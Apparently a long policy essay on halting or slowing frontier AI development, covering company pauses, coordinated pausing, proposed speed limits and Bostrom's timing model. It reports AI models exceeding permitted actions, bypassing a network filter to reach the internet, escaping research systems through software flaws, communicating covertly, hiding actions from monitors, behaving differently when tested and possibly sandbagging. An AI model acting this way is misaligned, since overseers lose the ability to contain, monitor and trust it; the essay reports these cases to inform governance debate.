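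The halt did not keep OpenAI from releasing a leading model. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the best results yet on several tests of hacking, mathematics and computer use. But nobody can say how far ahead the company would have been without the halt. Anthropic had paused some of its training at about the same time, so August was a poor test of what happens when one company stops while its closest rival continues.

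It is also hard to say how much safety OpenAI gained from the halt. The company built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when running without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement on the behaviour that caused the trouble, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of it came from work done during the halt. Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which makes part of the new monitoring system less dependable.

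The improved security failed within weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI research model was practising web searches in an environment that was supposed to contain only stored pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company admitting that it had assumed this was impossible when it argued that the run was safe.

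OpenAI responded with a broader halt than the one in August. It stopped all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. The news came out on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

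During this halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They escaped through previously unknown software flaws, and also found ways to communicate with each other when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the problems they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses, so the search also helped people outside the company.

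The September halt is better evidence for short local halts than the August one. The company had a specific question, whether its models could get out, and 11 days were enough to find several ways out and close them. But each halt followed a failure, and the September failure happened despite the August repairs. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that ad hoc decisions to slow down are not enough. He wants slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify across all the leading companies.

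### Anthropic's promise, and whether it should stop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet its own safety requirements, regardless of what its rivals were doing. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a much narrower commitment to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

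In effect, Anthropic went from promising to drop out of the race if necessary to promising to give up a lead if it has one. The six-month case in the table is a reasonable argument for the change. But the old promise was valuable in a way the new one isn't, because it committed the company before anyone knew how much money would be at stake, and other companies could have adopted the same rule. The new promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its lead and of the danger, and a company under commercial pressure can easily misjudge either. The episode also suggests that a single company is most likely to abandon a promise to halt when keeping it would start to hurt the company.

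The idea of a lone halt came up again in June 2026, when some critics responded to Anthropic's statement about pausing if its rivals did by saying it should go first. They suggested a halt of about three months, in which Anthropic would stop improving its models' capabilities, devote all its resources to safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask the other companies to join.

The critics expected the halt to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads they recalled talking about stopping if others did. They also thought it would alarm governments into acting. Their best evidence came from the spring, when Anthropic withheld Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities, from general release, and the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. The critics doubted that Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies could catch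 up much in three months if they ignored the halt.

Sceptics answered that Anthropic could halt alone only once, and that doing so would very probably not lead to a worldwide halt. If nobody followed, the company would have given up its position and influence for nothing. They also doubted that investors would forgive it. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes seemed to have helped its business, but it is harder to see how stopping all work on better models would win customers. Heath, writing about OpenAI's halt, suspected that the market would have reacted strongly if a listed company had done the same. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

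One argument for halting alone, that it hardly matters which company leads, leaves out the cases where a careful company's lead matters most. It holds that if a clever enough AI can solve alignment, any leader will use one to do it, since even a reckless company wants to keep control of its own systems, and that if alignment is extremely hard, every company will fail. But between these extremes, alignment could be solved with several months of extra care that only some companies would take. Giving up a careful company's lead would do the most damage in these cases, so how likely you think they are should largely decide whether you want Anthropic to stop for longer than its lead.

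The events of that summer provide a little evidence about whether companies follow each other. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July led it to investigate its own tests, where it found three cases of Claude getting into real systems without permission. One company's openness about an accident therefore quickly changed what another did, but there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI's halt made anyone else stop. The critics also proposed a much bigger step than either company took, so their prediction of a cascade remains untested.

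### Countries that stop alone

A national halt solves part of this problem because it applies to all rivals within the country. PauseAI calls for single countries to act now, but the obvious objection is that a country that halts alone only narrows its lead over everyone else.

Others could also catch up with a country that halts alone, but its lead may be longer than a single company's. An American company that stops alone has to worry about the American company just behind it. If all American companies stop, the nearest competitor is Chinese and, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, about six months behind. The law would also have to cover what American companies train abroad, or they could move their largest runs there. A country with no leading developer has no lead to lose, so its halt would mainly be a warning or an example.

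Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic about both. Governments exist to solve problems that private companies can't, and they already demand detailed evidence of safety before anyone flies a new airliner or runs a nuclear plant. He thinks it would be reasonable to require at least as much of AI companies, and to forbid them to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear standards. This would amount to a conditional halt before each new level of capability, lifted once a company is certified. But he accepts that foreign competition limits how much any one country can achieve this way and complicates the case for national restraint.

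In August 2026, about a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in developing the most powerful models. He warned that the leading companies could be gradually losing control of the technology, according to the Ukrainian outlet Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики*. There is no sign that his appeal caused OpenAI's decision, which the company attributed to the attack and to Astra's abilities.

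According to Condon, President Trump rejected the idea in September, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" and was going to keep it that way. If the lead is that large, the United States is in a better position than any other country to stop for a few months without losing it.

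## The case for slowing together without stopping

A company that halts alone gains at most the time its rivals need to catch up, and a treaty to halt everyone may be years away. A third option is for the leading developers to slow down together. None would fall behind the others, and all could keep building more capable systems at a rate that lets safety work keep up.

The reason for slowing down together is competition. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

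### Coordinated pausing

An early version of the idea came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, in September 2023. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever one frontier developer finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model, all of them should stop related work until it is safe to continue.

Say a company's tests show that its new model can help someone design a biological weapon. The company stops training that model and others like it, and doesn't release them. It restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research. Other developers hear about the result from the company or an outside auditor, and take the same steps with their own similar models. During the pause, the company isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Developers resume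 only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. Unrelated work can continue. Alaga and Schuett cite an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing for dangerous abilities, which advises developers to plan for pauses in advance so that they can use the idle chips for other work.

Participants could not release their most capable models for download, since nobody could restrict access afterwards. The scheme also leaves two large gaps, which its authors acknowledge. It doesn't specify how bad a test result has to be to count as a failure, and if only very bad results count, the pause might never happen. It also doesn't specify how alike two models have to be for both to stop, and a loose definition could extend the pause to nearly all frontier training.

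Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to do so. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. A law could also require the tests and the pause.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the agreement in particular, because it restricts deals between competitors to limit what they produce. A promise among rivals to withhold products can look like such a deal even if the motive is safety. Passing the news through an auditor might ease some of the concern, since the companies would not need to contact each other directly. A legal requirement would avoid most of the problem.

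### Waiting for a warning

Under coordinated pausing, developers halt only if a model fails a test. Supporters see several advantages over stopping immediately. Researchers would spend the halt studying stronger models than today's, which would be more like the dangerous ones. A failed test would also give governments and the public a concrete reason to support the halt, so it might last longer. And the plan is easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up anything today. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

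An unconditional halt is simpler to explain and harder to game than a conditional one. With a conditional halt, the dangerous model may also already exist when the halt begins, because developers usually test a model after they have trained at least part of it. One answer is to set the trigger well below the point at which a model could do serious damage.

That answer depends on the tests working, and they have become less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The outside testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Tests of a model's abilities are less vulnerable to this problem than tests of its behavior, but a model can also deliberately do badly on an ability test.

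The attack on Hugging Face was about as clear a warning as supporters of conditional halts could expect, but nobody had agreed in advance on a response. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, while Meta carried on. An agreement might not have changed what Meta did, but it would have settled who was supposed to stop and for how long.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September 2026 plan, Amodei wants developers to slow down now rather than wait for a failed test. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it to advance alignment. He would also use the time for more testing, more careful operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

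Amodei's first step would place outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, inside each frontier company. They would have continuous access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Access during training matters because checks before release come too late for accidents in internal testing, like the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.

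Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such an agreement raises the same antitrust problem as coordinated pausing, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. He proposes an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily.

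The last step is coordination with China and other authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. One of the levels in between is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. *Silly* (2026), from A Plebe's Site, quotes an interview in which Amodei called the speed limit "very difficult" because of the military reasons to keep going.

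The steps don't have to happen in order, so the plan doesn't depend entirely on China. But Amodei thinks that without China, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so the plan would achieve much less.

### A law to slow the frontier

Amodei had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, that AI was moving too fast for political institutions. Alongside the essay, Anthropic proposed a regulatory framework. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent testers would look for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

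The US government was already doing some of this without a framework. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. The last two principles go well beyond the June framework, which covered what developers must test and disclose and when a government could block a model.

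Federal rules would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that followed them would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei says Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time. Embedded evaluators have already begun work at Anthropic.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts it will bind anyone who doesn't want to be bound. He says evaluators are not getting an employee's full access, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy. A company with worse intentions could do the same and produce risk reports that meet the legal requirements but have little effect on its decisions.

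### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario "AI 2027", published a more ambitious proposal called *AI 2040*. It lays out "Plan A", a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the story, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. The economy still roughly doubles every year during this slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also force laboratories to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

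Plan A would gain about ten years, while Amodei hopes for one or two. In the story, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, whereas Amodei begins with what a single company can do. Plan A would also make all AI research public. Cheating would then be easier to spot, and companies would have less incentive to improve capabilities, since a company that paid for an advance would have to share it with every competitor.

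During a long slowdown, chips that nobody is using to advance AI can pile up. If the deal collapsed, both countries could put them to work at once, and AI could progress extremely fast. The paper therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to keep either side from racing ahead with its stockpile.

In August the same group suggested ways for the United States to start alone, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. All of them wanted the government to try out moderate measures immediately, but they disagreed about whether aggressive slowing should start right away or wait until AI can fully automate software engineering. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also favour preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

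### Can anyone measure a speed limit?

A speed limit needs something to measure. The AI Futures Project's August proposals rely on several different quantities:

| What the rule would limit | Suggested figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute left over for AI research | At least 70% must go to running models for outside customers | Companies could prepare training data in advance or get it back through a customer |
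| Compute spent on secret research | At least 25% must go to safety research with published results | Companies may avoid useful experiments that would reveal their methods |
| AI systems used to do AI research | Only models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Estimated risk of catastrophe | For example, below 1% per company per month | The estimate depends on the assessors' judgement |

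The first two rules together would leave 5% of a company's compute for improving capabilities. If the first rule required companies to use all their compute for outside customers, it would amount to a halt on frontier training. So the same auditors and records could enforce either policy, which may be useful to people who want a slowdown now and the option of a halt later.

None of the first three rules measures progress directly. If better algorithms let researchers do twice as much with the same chips, progress could speed up even though the company kept to its 5%. The authors also think a constant share of compute adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, and they would rather have that time later. Regulators could track scores on a broad set of capability tests and adjust the shares accordingly. Companies might then train models to score badly, though the authors think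 auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing how well it can do.

The New Indian Express argues that the comparison with SALT fails here. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground ones, which were harder to detect from a distance. By that standard, a treaty could not yet limit the speed of AI self-improvement. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doesn't know a good way to cap the rate of progress, which his approach to keeping control of AI would also require.

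Someone inside the company can see much more, including records of how many chips served customers last month and which model wrote the research code. So a rough speed limit within one country looks feasible if the inspectors have real access and some independence. A limit between countries that don't trust each other would need much stronger verification.

### Who should do the checking?

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but objects to letting the AI industry design its own oversight. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

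Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at the company, and that one who earns as much will probably be paid by people who have invested in it. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

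Amodei has a partial answer. He wants governments to require embedded evaluators, and made this one of his five principles for legislation. A law could stop a company from removing evaluators when they become inconvenient, but it wouldn't settle who employs them. The bank comparison is weaker than it looks because bank examiners work for the regulator. The AI Futures Project suggests using either a government agency or government-certified independent assessors.

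Government control also has a drawback, because officials might use a safety assessment to punish a company they dislike. This is plausible given that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, as The New Indian Express notes. The AI Futures Project thinks this is a particular problem with risk estimates, because nobody can prove that an assessor was biased. A minimum share of compute is a cruder requirement, but it would be the same for every company and cheating would be easier to prove.

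Karpf's larger complaint is that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is some evidence for this. Karpf's complaint is a good reason to put the plan into law, but not much of a reason to oppose slowing down.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wants American companies to slow down. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect its models from theft, and stop Chinese companies from distilling them (training other models on their answers to copy their abilities). The New Indian Express calls the combination an unresolved tension.

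If democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, extending that lead gives them more time to do so. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability. But because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and methods, it thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. MTS Live's *America First* asks whether the United States could therefore set the pace of AI alone, as the only country that can produce a frontier model.

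The conflict appears when Amodei asks for China's help. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States were also restricting China's access to computing power. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Adversaries have agreed to limit weapons before, and a ban on AI-made bioweapons might not require them to agree on who leads. But China would be much less likely to accept a speed limit that preserved the American lead.

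In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questions whether the lead matters as much as Amodei thinks. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a country would be leading in, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when drones also need factories, minerals and trained engineers. He warns that an overwhelming American lead might tempt China to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects while it still could.

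Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey governments when he talks about China, after warning that it might escape human control. This seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they kept it. Bauschard's question about military power is harder to answer, and it affects how far the United States can slow down. If being a few months behind would do little military damage, American companies could safely slow by more than their lead.

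### If danger begins at a fixed level

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it gains a particular ability, such as designing a virus that could cause a pandemic. The leading developer is 12 months from that ability, and a less careful rival is 18 months from it. If only the leader slows to half speed, it will need 24 months. The danger then arrives six months later than it would have, but the less careful developer gets the ability first.

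The result is better if the rival depends on copying the leader. If it always stays six months behind, it reaches the dangerous level after 30 months, and the world gains a full year. The AI Futures Project's estimate for China suggests that the real situation is between these cases.

How much the extra time helps depends on the danger. Better vaccines and more secure software help no matter whose model causes the harm. Alignment research helps only if the developer that reaches the dangerous level uses it, and if a year or two is enough to make real progress. Amodei thinks it is, because current models give researchers a lot to study. Yudkowsky thinks the work could take 30 years or more, so in his view a speed limit of this kind mostly postpones the disaster.

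The AI Futures Project's example figures fall between those views. It imagines that racing ahead would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good American regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. That would be a great improvement but still a terrible risk. If three companies each ran the 1% monthly risk that the project suggests as a limit, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group therefore prefers an international agreement, which could provide years or even decades more time.

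A limit on risk has one advantage over a limit on speed. A company would have to wait until it could show that it was below the limit, however long that took. If the limit were strict enough and alignment hard enough, the slowdown would become a halt.

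## The case against any moratorium

Some critics think a worldwide halt could do harm even if every country obeyed it, whereas most people who propose a halt or a slowdown assume that a worldwide halt would make everyone safer if governments could arrange and maintain one. The critics argue that safety research might stall, progress might jump when the halt ended, the enforcers might become too powerful, and people would go on dying of diseases that AI could have cured. Much of this criticism, but not all of it, doesn't apply to a company that stops alone for a few months.

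### Would alignment research stall?

Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that alignment is like other complicated engineering, where people rarely get a system right at the first attempt and improve it by seeing how it fails. They said researchers therefore needed models capable enough to fail in informative ways. A pause would have left researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4, which these critics thought developers could already align fairly well.

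The critics also pointed to the years before 2020, when nobody had a general-purpose model to study. Alignment researchers worked on theory and small experiments, and much of this work turned out to be of little use for language models. A more useful method, training models on people's ratings of their answers, came from developers with large models. It made the models both safer and more helpful, so it is hard to see how a rule could have allowed the progress in safety while stopping the progress in helpfulness.

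This was a good objection to a halt in 2023, and Amodei says much the same about that year's models. It is weaker now that existing models have attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic has deliberately produced similar behaviour by training a model on flawed tasks. Researchers can investigate why models behave this way, and test fixes, without building more capable ones.

Anthropic's experiment also counts against the critics' claim that training would tend to remove any hidden bad intentions from a model. They based this claim on developers' ability to read and adjust every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. But training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it made the model worse when the graders rewarded cheating.

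The objection still has some force against a long halt. If the hardest problems appear only in much more capable systems, as MIRI expects, ten years of work on today's models could miss them. MIRI's draft treaty would also ban substantial further training of old models, which would rule out some useful experiments. Carlsmith thinks a halt should allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. Researchers would need capable models and plenty of compute for this, and a rule that allows it is harder to write and enforce than a complete ban.

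The philosopher Nick Bostrom would put the pause later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have a system close to the dangerous level, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He would therefore move quickly to that point and then pause before releasing the system widely, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the dangerous system would already exist during the pause. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, so Bostrom's plan needs much better containment than OpenAI had that summer.

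A short halt by one company avoids most of this problem. Its researchers keep their newest model and have more time to study it.

### What piles up during a halt

Suppose a treaty stops large training runs for five years, while chipmakers and researchers carry on as before. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would quadruple during the halt. Better algorithms would also cut the operations needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 243, at the rate assumed in MIRI's draft treaty. Together, these gains would make a dollar spent on training go nearly 1,000 times as far when the halt ended. People call this stored-up potential an overhang.

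A sudden jump in AI capability could be more dangerous than the same progress made gradually. Gradual progress lets developers learn from each model's mistakes and use a well-tested model to check the next one. It also gives the rest of society time to adapt. After a big jump, the first model to show a new kind of failure might be far more capable than anything people had dealt with.

This concern is easy to overstate. The chips and ideas that pile up during a halt would have existed without it, and developers would have used them sooner. The figure of 1,000 also assumes that research continues at full speed. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and fewer people would be working on capabilities. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research and chip design would reduce the buildup further.

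Governments could also lift a halt in stages. Carlsmith would keep restraints in force and require new evidence of safety at each new level of capability, rather than have one pause after which the race resumes. This works only if governments are still cooperating when the halt ends. If one of them ends it by withdrawing, everyone has a reason to use the whole overhang immediately.

When a single company halts, its rivals keep using new chips and ideas as they appear, so little or no overhang builds up. A national halt could create more, especially in a country with most of the world's AI chips.

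### Who would enforce it, and who would end it

Restricting research would shrink the overhang, but it would take much more policing. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but stopping people from inventing better algorithms requires watching what researchers write and share. As chips and methods improve, dangerous training becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it and more people have to be watched.

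Critics in the 2023 debate feared that a decades-long halt would require something like a global police state, and that the damage to institutions and culture would outlast it. One accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but didn't think the evidence for catastrophe was nearly good enough.

They also doubted that a temporary halt would stay temporary. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent exit. The United States never banned new nuclear plants, yet its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules. An AI halt could last indefinitely if governments demanded proof of safety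 that nobody could supply. A growing overhang would give governments another reason not to lift the halt.

Bostrom describes another way a moratorium could keep being extended. Unlike the old and the sick, healthy middle-aged people have time to wait for safer AI. If healthy people are always in charge, each new group of leaders may decide to wait a little longer. Competition would normally prevent these repeated delays, but a single world authority has no competitors.

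Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power, but he mostly doesn't extend this worry to national regulation or to companies that stop unilaterally. A national regulator can tell companies when to stop and when to proceed without building any AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners without making them. Companies can share their secrets with the regulator and still compete with each other.

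No neutral body like this exists between countries. If the United States had to show its methods to international inspectors before resuming, it would worry that the inspectors might pass them to China. The two countries could share everything, but that would push them towards a single joint project. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith is especially worried about a halt that depends on one country or coalition, even a democratic one, having AI-powered military dominance. A treaty that only stops development would require countries to share far fewer secrets, but it doesn't settle how anyone would safely start again.

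Continuing without a halt can concentrate power too. The first company or government to control a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, and a halt could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates for the powers.

He also thinks a large coalition could probably maintain a halt for at least a few years by controlling compute, without policing research very closely. If so, the fear of a police state is mainly a reason to oppose halts that last for decades. This objection is a serious problem for MIRI's plan, which may need decades, but much less of a problem for a three-year halt.

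The fear that a ban would be permanent partly conflicts with the fear that people would evade it, since a ban that people can evade won't stop development for good. Carlsmith doubts that humanity could permanently give up superintelligence even if it wanted to, because enforcement would have too many gaps. But a ban could still lead to lasting, intrusive surveillance while secret projects continue.

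Bostrom finds a pause in which the leader in AI development uses up its own lead relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He worries more about a national moratorium, especially one that exempts national security, because it could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

### The cost of waiting

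About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people who die during a delay may miss out on extremely long and healthy lives. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if left untreated.

Bostrom's paper considers only people who are alive today. It first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be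 below 33%.

A moratorium raises a different question, since people can build superintelligence later, when it is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk from AI starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction every year as safety research continues. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate *m*₀, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate drops to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

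*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. With a starting risk of 20% and the same rate of decline, it is only eight months. Faster progress can shorten the wait because the work is done sooner. If a 50% risk falls by nine-tenths each year, the best delay is 1.7 years. But if it falls by only 1% a year, an immediate launch is best for people now alive, because too many of them would die before the risk fell much.

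Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay in his model is about 35 years. So someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can accept the model and still want a halt lasting decades.

### When to stop waiting

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but many people are young and unlikely to die soon. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a delay of a few years, but it is too low for a delay of several decades, because the people now alive would grow old during it.

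For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years.

Reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, while a year's delay loses about 60 million. So another year of waiting is worth it if it reduces the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

More exactly, let *P* be the risk if developers launch now, *P*′ the risk if they launch in a year, and *c* the chance of dying from something else in between. Someone's chance of surviving the launch is 1 − *P* now and (1 − *c*)(1 − *P*′) in a year. Waiting gives the better chance when

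*P* − *P*′ > *c*(1 − *P*′)

The right-hand side is never more than *c*, so delay is worthwhile as long as AI risk falls each year by more than the yearly loss from waiting. When AI is very dangerous, a smaller fall is enough, because many of the people who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls quickly at first, as researchers fix the easier problems, then more and more slowly. The table shows whether each further year is worth waiting for under three estimates of the yearly loss from waiting: Bostrom's death rate, Carlsmith's death rate, and Carlsmith's 0.1% estimate for catastrophes unrelated to AI.

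| Year of waiting | AI risk at the end of the year | Fall during the year | Wait if the cost is 2.5%? | Wait if it is 0.75%? | Wait if it is 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 11% | 3 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.5 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 8.5% | 1 point | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 8% | 0.5 points | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | 7.7% | 0.3 points | No | No | Yes |
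| 7 | 7.5% | 0.2 points | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | 7.45% | 0.05 points | No | No | No |

People now alive would do best to wait two years on Bostrom's figure and four on Carlsmith's. Bostrom gets a similar result from a more detailed model in which safety progress is very fast for about four months, fairly fast for another year, and slow after that. In one version of that model, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%.

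The rule can recommend launching a system that is still very dangerous. In this example, AI still has an 8.5% chance of killing everyone after four years, and launching is better than waiting only because another year would barely reduce that risk. The recommendation would change if researchers had good reason to expect a breakthrough in year ten, since the gains from waiting would then no longer shrink every year. But the rule counts against PauseAI's position, which demands proof of safety regardless of how much harm each extra year of waiting does.

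### Counting future generations

Unlike ordinary deaths during a delay, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. If you give most of the weight to future people, the main risk of waiting is therefore that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation before superintelligence can help prevent it. Carlsmith's figure for this risk, 0.1% a year, amounts to roughly 10% over a century. In the example, using this figure extends the wait from four years to seven.

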